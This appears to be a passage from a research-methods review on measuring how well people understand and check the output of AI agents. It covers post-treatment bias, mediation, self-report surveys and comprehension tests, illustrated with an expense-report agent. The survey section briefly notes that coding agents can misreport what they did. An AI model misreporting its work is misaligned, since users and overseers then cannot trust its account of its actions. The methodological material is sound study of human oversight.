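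Studies also differ in what they count as a hit. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which tested AI models as judges, counts accepting a correct answer as a hit, as the calculation here does. If a study instead counts catching an error as a hit, *d*′ stays the same but the sign of *c* reverses.

### How sorting by belief can create a false effect

Signal detection sorts outputs by whether they are correct, which the researcher can set in advance. Sorting people by whether they believe the output is riskier, because their belief is affected by what they see.

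An experiment might test whether explaining step two makes people check it less. The amounts are wrong, and the researcher randomly assigns people to two groups, or arms, one that sees the amounts with an explanation and one that sees them without. Each arm has 100 careful people, who check 80% of the time, and 100 casual people, who check 20% of the time. The explanation doesn't change how often anyone checks, but it mentions the date of the exchange rate, and some careful people notice that the date is wrong.

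| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people who believe the amounts | 50 | 20 |
| Casual people who believe the amounts | 90 | 90 |
| Believers who check | 58 of 140 (41%) | 34 of 110 (31%) |
| Non-believers who check | 42 of 60 (70%) | 66 of 90 (73%) |
| Everyone who checks | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The explanation didn't change how often anyone checked, but it moved 30 careful people out of the group of believers, and those who remained were mostly casual. As a result, believers who saw the explanation checked less often than believers who didn't. A researcher who compared only the believers would wrongly conclude that the explanation made people complacent.

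Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, because the researcher sorts people by something that the treatment, here the explanation, has already affected. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show where the error comes from. In a simple case, the difference between the two groups of believers is

true effect + (effect of carefulness on checking) × (difference in the share of careful people).

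The true effect here is zero. Careful people check 60 percentage points more often than casual people, and they make up 50 of the 140 believers without the explanation (36%) but 20 of the 110 with it (18%). Multiplying 0.60 by the difference in their share, −0.175, gives −0.105, which is the whole of the apparent fall in checking from 41% to 31%. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two groups would still contain different proportions of careful people. The researcher also can't know the direction of the bias in advance. If the explanation had mainly changed the minds of casual people, checking among believers would have appeared to rise.

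Montgomery and colleagues produced the same problem in a real experiment. They showed about 1,200 people a short biography of a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a random half, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. On average, this endorsement lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then deliberately split people by how close they felt the judge's politics were to their own, a question asked after the biography. Among those who felt close to her, the endorsement seemed to *raise* support by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made her look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it.

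Adding belief to a regression as a control variable causes the same bias as splitting the sample by belief, and so does dropping people who fail a comprehension test they took after seeing the output. If an explanation helps some people pass the test, those who pass with it are a different mix from those who pass without it. Dropping people who fail is still tempting in studies of understanding, because they may not have paid attention. Montgomery and colleagues found at least one of these practices in 35 of 75 political science experiments published in three leading journals from 2012 to 2014.

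The same bias can arise when only one branch gets a follow-up question. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials received emails from senders with Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials replied to 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of those from non-Latino white names, and the researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. Only officials who replied could be included in that comparison, and the sender's name had affected who replied. Schröppel's correction rates have the same weakness, because the display may have affected who noticed the mistake and so had a chance to correct it.

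### Sorting people by what they would have believed

Comparing believers is safe only if the explanation changes nobody's belief. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states the condition as *M*(1) = *M*(0), where *M*(1) is what a person would believe with the explanation and *M*(0) is what they would believe without it. Finding no significant difference in average belief doesn't establish this, because the explanation may have persuaded some people and dissuaded just as many others.

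In 2002, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed sorting people by both values into groups they called principal strata. A person's stratum doesn't depend on which version they see, so comparing the two versions within one stratum gives a causal effect. VUMC's *Principal Stratification* (2018), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a trial in intensive care. The treatment saved lives, so the survivors in the two arms were different kinds of patients. To find out how the treatment affected patients' thinking, researchers would have to compare the arms only among patients who would have survived in either one.

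For the expense report, if the explanation never persuades anyone to believe the wrong amounts, each arm has these strata:

| Would believe without explanation | Would believe with explanation | Careful | Casual | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 90 | 34 of 110 (31%) |
| Yes | No | 30 | 0 | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| No | No | 50 | 10 | 42 of 60 (70%) |

Within each stratum, people check equally often with and without the explanation, so the false effect disappears. But a researcher can't fill in this table in a real study, because each person sees only one version.

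The researcher can still work out a range for the explanation's effect on checking among people who would believe the amounts either way (the top row). With the explanation, all 110 believers belong to the top row, and 34 of them check (31%). Without it, there are 140 believers, of whom 58 check, but nobody knows which 110 belong to the top row. If the other 30 all checked, 28 of the 110 did (25%). If none of the 30 checked, 58 of the 110 did (53%). The effect could therefore be anything from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of 5. Even this range assumes that the explanation never persuades anyone, which is doubtful because explanations often make people more likely to accept an answer. A narrower range needs further assumptions that the data can't confirm.

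### Designs that avoid the problem, and what they cost

The simplest protection is to compare whole arms before looking at any branch. Half the people in each arm checked, so the explanation had no average effect on checking. The researcher can also count combined outcomes for everyone, such as believing the wrong amounts and not checking them, which happened with 82 of 200 people without the explanation and 76 of 200 with it. That small fall is a real effect of the explanation, though it comes entirely from the change in belief. Comparing whole arms can't show whether the explanation works differently for different people, and an effect on a small group may disappear in the average.

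To look at different groups of people separately, the researcher can sort them by something measured before they see the explanation. If a short questionnaire had identified the careful people beforehand, the researcher would have seen that neither group changed how often it checked. But a questionnaire about carefulness may make people more careful. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse this trade-off, including a design that randomly assigns each person to answer such questions before or after the treatment. They derive ranges for the effect under each design, so researchers can see how far their conclusion depends on assumptions about either bias.

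The researcher could also measure belief before giving the explanation, by showing everyone the amounts, asking whether they are right, and then showing the explanation to a random half. Initial believers who get the explanation can then be fairly compared with those who don't. But this measures the explanation's effect on people who have already committed to an answer, and people tend to stick to their answers. That tendency may partly explain the low rate of switching to correct advice in the data from Berger and colleagues.

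Asking everyone every follow-up question prevents the gaps that arise when only one branch answers a question. But it makes the survey longer, and some questions will fit some respondents badly. Questions that hint at a mistake also have to wait until after the user's next action. Asking everyone also doesn't make believers in the two arms comparable, because the two groups of believers are still different mixes of people.

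Researchers can randomise whether the output is correct. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people saw factual claims with an AI's verdict on each, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Each participant saw correct and incorrect verdicts, given with high and low certainty. The type of explanation varied between participants. With this design, researchers can test whether an explanation changes how people respond to correct verdicts and how they respond to incorrect ones, without sorting anyone by belief. The design may be less realistic, since participants may see far more errors than they would at work and become suspicious.

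The AI's correctness should also vary within each kind of task. Biswas and colleagues gave the AI a different fixed accuracy for each task, which let them track how the same person's expectations changed between tasks. But if people relied on the AI more for pictures, this design can't show whether that was because of the AI's accuracy or the type of question.

Asking everyone about both hypothetical cases also avoids sorting people by belief, but it measures intentions and not actions.

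### Whether understanding caused the action

Even a well-controlled experiment on explanations doesn't show that understanding changed what people did, because an explanation might improve understanding and also affect the next action in some other way.

Imagine that the expense agent gets a new page for step two, which states the date of the exchange rate and adds a button for changing it. A researcher randomly gives 100 people the old page and 100 the new one:

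| | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 50 | 70 |
| Correct the rate | 40 | 60 |
| Of those who pass, correct the rate | 26 of 50 (52%) | 46 of 70 (66%) |
| Of those who fail, correct the rate | 14 of 50 (28%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

These numbers come from a case in which understanding had no effect on whether people corrected the rate. They still make it look as if better understanding produced at least some of the extra corrections, because the new page improves understanding, more people correct the rate on it, and on both pages those who understand correct it more often. Each group had 50 careful and 50 casual people. The careful ones were more likely to pass and also more likely to correct the rate, whether or not they passed. The button then made everyone 20 percentage points more likely to correct it.

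Researchers call understanding a mediator if the page affects the action by changing understanding. A common way to test for this, usually credited to the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny, is to measure how much of the page's effect remains after controlling for understanding. Here that method would attribute about 4 of the 20 percentage points to understanding, when the true number is zero. Randomly assigning the page makes the top two rows of the table fair comparisons, but it doesn't make people who pass comparable with people who fail, because passing wasn't randomly assigned.

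A precise definition shows why the problem is hard. Write *Y*(*t*, *m*) for what a person does with page *t* and understanding *m*, and *M*(*t*) for the understanding they would have with page *t*, where 1 is the new page and 0 the old one. The total effect has two parts:

- through understanding: *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))
- by other routes: *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

Both contain *Y*(1, *M*(0)), which is what the person would do with the new page but only the understanding that the old page would have given them. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it from other people. They usually assume sequential ignorability, which requires that the page is random and that understanding is as good as random among people with the same page and the same measured background. As Montgomery and colleagues point out, this essentially assumes that no unmeasured trait affects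 both understanding and action, but carefulness is such a trait.

Measuring carefulness beforehand would help, but it would not remove the problem of belief. A page that makes the amounts look doubtful may lead people to read more closely and, separately, to correct the rate. The page has then changed a belief that affects both understanding and the action. Controlling for that belief brings back post-treatment bias, while ignoring it leaves the comparison unfair. The standard assumption therefore fails here, however many traits the researcher measured at the start.

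Changing understanding directly gives stronger evidence. A researcher could teach a random half of the workers how the agent picks its exchange rate, without changing the page. It is difficult, though, to teach this without also making workers suspicious of the rate. It is easier to test the parts of the page separately by giving four groups the date, the button, both or neither. If the date alone increases corrections, understanding becomes a more likely cause, although the date may just act as a warning. When researchers have only the original experiment, they can calculate how strong the effect of an unmeasured trait would have to be to account for the result.

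### Steps by the same person are not independent

In a task with several steps, each person gives several answers, and these tend to be alike. Someone who checks step two probably also checks step three. Twenty people who each judge ten steps give 200 answers, but these contain less information than answers from 200 different people. If the correlation between two answers by the same person is 0.3, the usual adjustment divides 200 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7, which leaves the equivalent of about 54 independent answers. A researcher who treats all 200 as independent will find many "significant" differences that are due to chance. Biswas and colleagues had 7,200 rounds from 240 people, and allowed for this by grouping each person's rounds when they calculated the uncertainty.

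A second problem remains even with that adjustment, because an action at one step changes the next output. The total at step four is right if the worker corrects the exchange rate at step two and wrong if she doesn't. So whether people see a correct total depends partly on how careful they are.

Suppose 50 careful and 50 casual people use the agent. As before, careful people check a step 80% of the time and casual people 20%, and everyone who checks step two fixes it. Forty careful and 10 casual people then see a correct total, while 10 careful and 40 casual people see a wrong one. If they check step four at their usual rates, 34 of the 50 people with a correct total check it (68%), compared with 16 of the 50 with a wrong total (32%). People appear to check correct totals about twice as often as wrong ones, even though the total has no effect on whether they check.

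Researchers can break this link by fixing the outputs in advance. Biswas and colleagues scripted the AI's answers, and Poelitz and colleagues used recorded turns, so nothing a participant did could change what came next. This makes each step a fair test, but participants never face the consequences of missing a mistake or benefit from fixing one. A compromise is to let people act at step two, then give everyone the same file before step three, with a planted error included at random. Knowing that their corrections may be discarded could discourage participants from making any.

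If the task has to run naturally, statistical methods can give more weight to people whose earlier actions were unusual for someone with their history. This makes the group that sees correct totals more like the group that sees wrong ones. These methods work only if the researcher has recorded everything that affected both the earlier and later actions. Without that record, the researcher can still assign people to different versions of the agent at the start and compare their finished reports. That comparison is fair whatever happens between the steps, but it can't show which step caused the difference.

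## Surveys: what people say they understand, and how it compares with tests

Surveying people about their AI tools takes much less time and money than assigning workers to different versions of an agent. Most people say that they understand what their tools do and that they check the results. But when researchers also test people, these answers often turn out to be too generous, and people have trouble telling which parts they have understood.

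### What software practitioners say about their agents

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied people who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex to write software. These agents edit files and run commands, and they often stop to ask for permission first. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026. They used themes from the interviews to write the answer options for an online survey, which 115 practitioners completed.

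In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behave, 24.3% said they partly did, 0.9% said they didn't, and the rest weren't sure. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described partial understanding or none. One understood "only observable things". Another couldn't tell what an agent's sub-agents, the helpers it launches to work in parallel, were doing.

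Salerno and colleagues warn that the two groups aren't directly comparable. They recruited survey respondents through Reddit, LinkedIn and professional contacts, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents. The format probably matters too, because respondents can quickly tick "full", while interviewees have to describe what they understand and soon reach a part they can't.

Other answers suggest that respondents meant something modest by full understanding. In the same survey, 62.6% had doubts about whether agents do what they claim to be doing, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents claimed full understanding and also had these doubts. The two answers are compatible, since knowing that agents can misreport their work is an important part of understanding them. But those 41 people can't have meant that they always know what an agent has done.

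Small changes in wording also made a large difference. Of the 107 respondents who reached the questions about permission requests, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. So at least 24 people said they paid close attention but didn't say they read carefully. Of the same 107 respondents, 33.6% said they skimmed the requests, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

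Most respondents also said they review an agent's work. They reported going through the changes by hand (73.9%), reading the agent's reasoning or logs (67.0%), and using another tool or agent to check the work (39.1%). But 42.1% said they sometimes skip the reasoning or stop reading it early because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of it. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver some code, they would read none of it, test it and ship it. People can truthfully say they review an agent's work and still leave much of it unread, so these percentages don't show how often they miss a faulty step.

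### What the public says about checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the population on age, gender, race and ethnicity, region and income. 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers then asked, in an open-ended question, whether people check the results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 24% said they rarely or never do.

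The 75% is probably too high as an estimate of careful checking. It includes 250 people who said that they check without saying how often. The question also came right after two others about how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds it makes, such as invented facts and wrong answers, so some respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they accept whatever the AI gives them.

People also mean different things by "checking". About a quarter of the 890 described comparing the output with another source, such as a website or a search engine. Others read it through for tone or relevance, which won't reveal a plausible but wrong figure. 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when errors are hard to spot.

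The answers are more useful as a list of reasons for not checking the output. Some people don't check because the task is unimportant, and some because the AI has usually been right. Others think checking defeats the purpose of using AI to save time. One respondent wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." A better explanation of the output would do little for someone who has decided not to spend time checking.

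In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people in office and professional jobs, and asked how much critical thinking each had involved. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task. So confidence may well affect whether people check the AI's output. But the same people reported both their confidence and their thinking, and they may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks that needed little thought anyway.

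### Why people think they understand more than they do

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain a device had shown them how little they knew about it.

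The ratings fell much less, or not at all, when people had to retell the plot of a film or describe a procedure such as following a recipe. People can easily notice that they have forgotten how a film ends. But when they know that a lock's key turns and its bolt moves, they can mistake this for knowing what happens in between. Rozenblit and Keil also found more overconfidence about devices whose parts are mostly visible, perhaps because people confuse what they can see with what they know.

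If the same is true of AI output, people should be better at judging whether they know what an agent did than whether they know how. Suppose a researcher asks the office worker if she understands how the agent converted her francs. She remembers a column of francs, a column of dollars and a line about exchange rates. None of it confused her, so she says yes. If the researcher then asks her to explain the conversion, she will probably say the agent multiplied by the exchange rate, and only then realise she doesn't know which day's rate it used.

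People also judge their understanding partly by how easily they can read something. Difficult text makes them slow down and reread, which is a sign that they may be missing something. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent AI answers weaken this signal and encourage people, especially novices, to accept answers without verifying them. Ease of reading is a poor guide to whether an AI answer is correct, because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

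People could find many of these gaps by quickly testing themselves, but they seldom do. In experiments by Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021), students read texts and rated how well they had learned them. In most cases, students learned no more when they gave ratings than from reading alone, partly because they didn't try to recall the material before answering. They learned much more when the researchers told them to recall it first.

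Even people who do think back may test their memory instead of their understanding. Readers who don't know what kind of test to expect give ratings that predict their memory of a text better than their ability to draw conclusions from it. The worker may remember the $690 perfectly and count that as understanding, though remembering the figure doesn't show whether the employer will accept it.

### Over-rating every step, or misjudging which steps are weak

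A person can rate their understanding too high overall and still know which steps they understand least. Ratings can also be right on average but wrong for every step. In this invented example, two workers get the same scores on a test of each step of the expense report but rate their understanding differently. Scores and ratings are out of 100.

| Step | Test score of both | Worker A's rating | Worker B's rating |
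|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the receipts | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| Converting the francs | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Sorting the expenses | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Adding them up | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| Average | 55 | 75 | 55 |

Worker A overrates her understanding of every step by 20 points, but she ranks the steps correctly by how well she understands them. Worker B's average rating is exactly right, but he gives his highest rating to the step he understands least. If each has time to check only one step, A will check the conversion and may find the wrong rate, while B will check the addition, which contains no error.

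Over-rating still does harm if people check every step they rate below some level. With a cutoff of 60, someone with accurate ratings would check both the conversion and the sorting, while A would check only the conversion. So over-rating leads people to check too few steps, while poor ranking leads them to check the wrong ones. This is much like the difference between *c*, the tendency to believe outputs, and *d*′, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

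A survey that reports only average ratings can't detect B's problem. To detect it, the researcher needs several ratings and several test scores from each person.

### How closely ratings follow test scores

Psychologists have studied this kind of ranking for decades with ordinary texts. In the usual experiment, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each one, and then take the tests. The researcher calculates the correlation between each person's predictions and scores. Across 94 studies, the average correlation is only 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.26. A separate meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), calls learners "strikingly poor" at monitoring their own comprehension.

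Many of these studies use a correlation called gamma (*γ*), which compares a person's texts two at a time. If *C* is the number of pairs in which the text with the higher rating also has the higher score, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower score, then

*γ* = (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*C* + *D*)

Worker A gets all six pairs of steps in the right order, so her gamma is 1. Worker B gets one right and five wrong, so his is −0.67. A gamma of 0.24 means that in 62% of pairs, a person scores higher on the text they rated higher. Guessing would give 50%.

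Some of this weakness comes from the tests. If a test has only a few questions, luck has a large effect on the scores, and even people who judge their own understanding perfectly would seem to misjudge it. If half the variation in scores were luck, the highest possible measured correlation would be √0.5, or about 0.71. A measured correlation of 0.24 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.34, which is still weak.

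*Metacomprehension*, a review of this research, argues that the usual method may itself lower accuracy, and presents evidence that people can judge their comprehension well when a different method is used. So 0.24 is a reasonable guide to what to expect when a researcher shows people some text and asks how well they understood it, but it is probably not a fixed limit on how well people can judge their own understanding.

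Skilled people aren't necessarily better at judging their own understanding. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, a meta-analysis covering 2,406 people, found that better learners were slightly worse at telling what they would remember from what they would forget. They remembered more of the items they had expected to forget. Researchers therefore shouldn't rely on experts' self-ratings without testing them.

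### Self-ratings and performance when people work with AI

Explainable AI researchers have known for some time that subjective measures can mislead. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had people judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. Participants' opinions of the system did not predict how well they performed with it.

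*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) measured both over-rating and ranking. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They rated their confidence after every answer and estimated their total score at the end. Both ratings measure how far people believe their answers are correct rather than how much they understand, but these beliefs can be wrong in the same two ways.

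Participants got 12.98 questions right on average and thought they had got 16.50 right. Many may have been rating ChatGPT's performance rather than their own. When describing how they had worked, 145 of the 246 said they relied on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. On average, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have scored 17.74, but it scored 13.65. Some of the guesses must have been above the maximum of 20, which inflates that average a little. Before they started, participants had predicted that they would score 15.96, so their estimate moved further from their actual score after they worked through the questions.

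A second study added a group without AI and promised participants a small bonus for estimating their score accurately:

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Actual score, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Over-estimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Ranking of right above wrong answers | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The last row shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Participants were only a little better than guessing at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with or without ChatGPT.

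Both groups also over-estimated their scores by almost the same amount. In the second study, the only one to recruit its own comparison group, ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by about 3.5 points each, so the over-estimation barely changed. Fernandes and colleagues present over-estimation as a risk of using AI. It looked worse with AI in the first study, but that study's comparison was with an earlier sample of people who had worked without AI.

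People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI over-estimated their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. The effect is small, but it suggests caution when technically skilled people say in surveys that they understand their tools.

People sometimes under-rate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a final test out of 6, and all five groups did better than they had predicted. People who had worked without AI under-estimated their score by an average of 0.93 points, and people who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. Confidence also predicted which answers were correct better than in the study by Fernandes and colleagues, with an AUC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, though the difference between these two figures could easily be due to chance. The researchers could calculate an AUC for only 401 of the 704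 participants, because it compares confidence on right and wrong answers, and the others had answered everything correctly or everything incorrectly. A study of a four-step task would lose many people for the same reason.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) measured understanding more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots. One worked like a standard chatbot, one prompted people to explain the material back to it, one offered contrasting views, and one gave hints. In one task, participants had 6 to 8 minutes to learn an academic concept. They then rated their understanding out of 5 and wrote an answer, which a researcher graded out of 3.

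People who used the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on average, and their average grade was 1.90. With the chatbot that asked people to explain the concept back, the average self-rating was lower, at 4.32, and the average grade was higher, at 2.36. If 1 on the rating scale counts as 0% and 5 as 100%, people rated themselves at 91% and scored 63% with the standard chatbot, compared with 83% and 79% with the one that asked for explanations. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth would predict this, since having to explain something reveals the gaps in people's understanding and gives them a chance to fill them.

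The evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. With about 20 people in each group, the difference in grades between these two chatbots was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The standard chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the quizzes and summaries the others offered, and any of these differences could have affected learning. The conversion to percentages is also rough, because someone who gives themselves 5 out of 5 may mean only that they understood enough for a short task.

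In their discussion, Eleftheriou and colleagues also make the standard chatbot look worse by comparing its users' self-rating of 4.65 with a grade of 1.40 from a different task, a coin-weighing puzzle marked out of 4. They describe the people who explained the concept back as underconfident, but those people's self-rating (83%) was higher than their score (79%).

Still, the results for the standard chatbot resemble those of other studies in which people had a finished AI answer in front of them. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study rated their understanding highly but misjudged most of the runs. Respondents to Hümmer and colleagues' survey said they could prove solutions more often than they submitted correct ones.

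### The case for asking anyway

Self-report takes far less time and work than testing. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people, who took a median of under 12 minutes to respond. Eleftheriou and colleagues ran a session of 25 to 40 minutes for each of their 85 participants, with a researcher watching, and then had to grade the answers. A test also needs an answer key. Researchers can prepare one for an expense report they designed, but they usually can't for the thousands of different things people ask an AI to do at work.

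People can also report confusion that a test would miss, since someone can pass a multiple-choice question by guessing. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that it was hard to understand what an agent had done from the final result alone. That complaint is useful whatever the person would have scored on a test. In groups that tend to overrate their understanding, a report of confusion probably deserves more weight than a claim to understand.

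The most important argument for self-report is that people act on what they think they understand. A worker who thinks she has understood step two will move on to step three, whether or not she knows which rate the agent used. Research on studying rests on the same assumption. In a thesis on how students learn from texts, Brasfield (2024) notes that students who misjudge which texts they have understood may reread the wrong ones. Asking students or workers how well they think they understand something may therefore predict what they will reread or check better than testing them would.

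Researchers who collect both self-reported understanding and test results can find out which predicts behaviour better by looking at people for whom the two disagree. Suppose 30 people feel sure about a step but fail the test, and 30 feel unsure but pass. If the unsure people check the output much more often, felt understanding predicts checking better than test results do, even though it is a worse measure of what people know. This wouldn't prove that feeling unsure caused the checking.

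The argument supports using self-ratings to predict actions, but not as evidence that a new explanation helps people understand. An explanation that made everyone feel sure but taught them nothing would still raise the ratings, and it might lead people to check the output less.

### Survey questions worth asking

General questions about AI produce the least useful answers, because each respondent has a different task and a different standard in mind. It is better to ask about one recent occasion:

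| Common question | Better question | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you understand what the agent does?" | "Think of the last task you gave it. What did it do, step by step?" | An account that the researcher can compare with a log, if there is one |
| "How well did you understand the result?" | "Which step would you find hardest to explain to a colleague?" | The respondent's own ranking of the steps |
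| "Do you check the results?" | "Did you check the last result? What did you compare it with?" | Whether the check could have found a mistake |
| "Do you trust the agent?" | "Of the last ten results you used, how many do you think contained a mistake?" | A number that the researcher can test against a sample of results |

The question about checking should include "I didn't look" as an answer and be worded to make that answer easy to choose, for example by mentioning that people often don't have time. Questions about checking should come before any questions about AI's mistakes. People may still misremember, and what they say they delegate to AI can differ from what they actually delegate.

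If the survey includes a self-rating, the researcher can ask for an explanation first. Asking "How did the agent get the dollar amounts?" and then "How well do you understand how it got them?" should give a more realistic rating than asking the second question alone. In a study of what people do next, both questions must come after the worker has acted. The researcher could also ask a random half of respondents to explain first, then compare the two groups' ratings to see how much higher people rate their understanding when they haven't tried to explain.

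A survey can also include a small test. The researcher could show everyone the same short output, such as the four steps of the expense report, and ask them to rate their understanding of each step and answer one question about it. Four steps are too few to judge reliably whether any one person can tell which steps they understand better than others. But with a few hundred respondents, the researcher could see which steps people most often claim to understand and get wrong.

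## Tests of what people understood

Whether someone passes a test of understanding depends heavily on the question. The office worker might be able to list the agent's four steps but not know which exchange rate it used. Or she might know the rate but be unable to predict what the agent would do with a receipt in euros.

### Predicting what an output will do

Someone who understands a piece of code should be able to say what it will return for a given input. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course. Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160. A task began with a description of a function and one example, and the student typed what the function should return for three inputs. The student then saw code an AI model had written for the same problem and typed what that code would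 actually return for the same inputs. The code was wrong in half of the tasks.

One problem was to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "dog" and "cab", the function should return "bac" and "god". A faulty version reversed the words, sorted them and then reversed each word again, so it returned "cab" and "dog". A student who understood the problem but didn't follow the code would probably fail by predicting "bac" and "god".

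Students passed each part of a task only if they got all three of its predictions right. They passed the description part in 95 tasks (59%) and the code part in 52 (32.5%). In 55 tasks, they could say what the function should do but not what the code did. The strict scoring makes both pass rates look low, since someone with a 70% chance of getting each prediction right would pass about 34% of the time.

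Another weakness of the scoring is that it shows whether students read the code only when the code is faulty. Correct code returns exactly what the description calls for, so a student who has solved the description can type the same three answers again without reading the code. Students did significantly better on correct code, as they would have if they had ignored the code.

Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer in both parts at least once when the code returned something else. Zi and colleagues think the students assumed the code was correct, even though the researchers had warned them that it might not be. They may be right, but only three students said they had assumed this. The software also required an answer before students could continue, so those who couldn't follow the code could reasonably have guessed the answer they got from the description. An "I can't tell" option and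 a question about whether the code was correct would have separated the two explanations.

People can also fail a prediction test despite understanding something useful about the code. Half of the students (16) described a case where they thought the code was wrong but couldn't predict its output. Ten of them could point to exactly where the code departed from the description. They would have scored nothing on that prediction task, but they knew enough to reject the code or tell the model what to fix. Conversely, a patient student could pass by tracing the faulty program line by line and predicting "cab" and "dog", without noticing that its last step undoes its first.

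The code came from Code Llama, an older model that the researchers chose in June 2024. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on exercises like these, but this difference matters less because the researchers set the share of faulty code themselves. The main difficulty probably remains with newer models. Eighteen students said the code used Python features they hadn't learned, such as a compact way of reversing a word, and newer models use these features too.

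### Recalling the steps an agent took

After an agent's run, researchers can ask people to list what the agent did and compare each list with the record of the run. They usually calculate precision, which is the share of the listed steps that the agent took, and recall, which is the share of the agent's steps that the person listed.

The expense agent read the receipts, converted the francs, sorted the expenses and added them up. Suppose the worker says that the agent read the receipts, checked them against her employer's rules and added them up. The agent took two of the three steps she named, so her precision is 67%. She named two of the four steps it took, so her recall is 50%. A colleague who says only that the agent read the receipts has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Researchers need both scores because people can raise their precision by saying little and their recall by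 listing everything an agent might do.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Little harm is likely if the worker forgets that the agent sorted the expenses, but if she wrongly believes that it checked her employer's rules, she has a reason not to check them herself.

Wu and colleagues calculated both scores when their 20 participants reviewed flawed runs with or without a diagram of the steps:

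| Average result | Chat and results only | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Steps: precision | 95% | 98% |
| Steps: recall | 78% | 94% |
| Tools: precision | 79% | 89% |
| Tools: recall | 66% | 84% |
| Set questions about the process | 57% | 82% |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.47 |
| Correct verdicts on the run | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

People seldom invented steps, but they left some out. Even without the diagram, they named more than three quarters of the main steps, perhaps because the chat window showed a checklist of them. They did worse on questions about how the agent had organised the steps and data, and worse still at judging whether the run had succeeded. So listing an agent's steps correctly is weak evidence that someone could catch its mistakes. The worker, for example, would get full credit for "it converted the francs" whichever rate she thought it had used.

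Every run contained an error, so the diagram may have improved people's verdicts just by making them more suspicious. But suspicion alone would have helped about equally in every task, and the diagram helped most in tasks where the error was visible in it. In the two tasks where this was clearest, 70% of those who found the error said the diagram had helped them notice it. Including some runs without errors would have shown whether the diagram only made people more suspicious.

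How people used the diagram seems to have mattered more than whether they opened it. Two participants looked only at the diagram, and both misjudged the run. Those who looked at the diagram and the output separately judged it correctly in 4 of 8 sessions. Those who compared sources, such as the output and the original request, were right in 11 of 13 sessions with the diagram and 6 of 10 without it.

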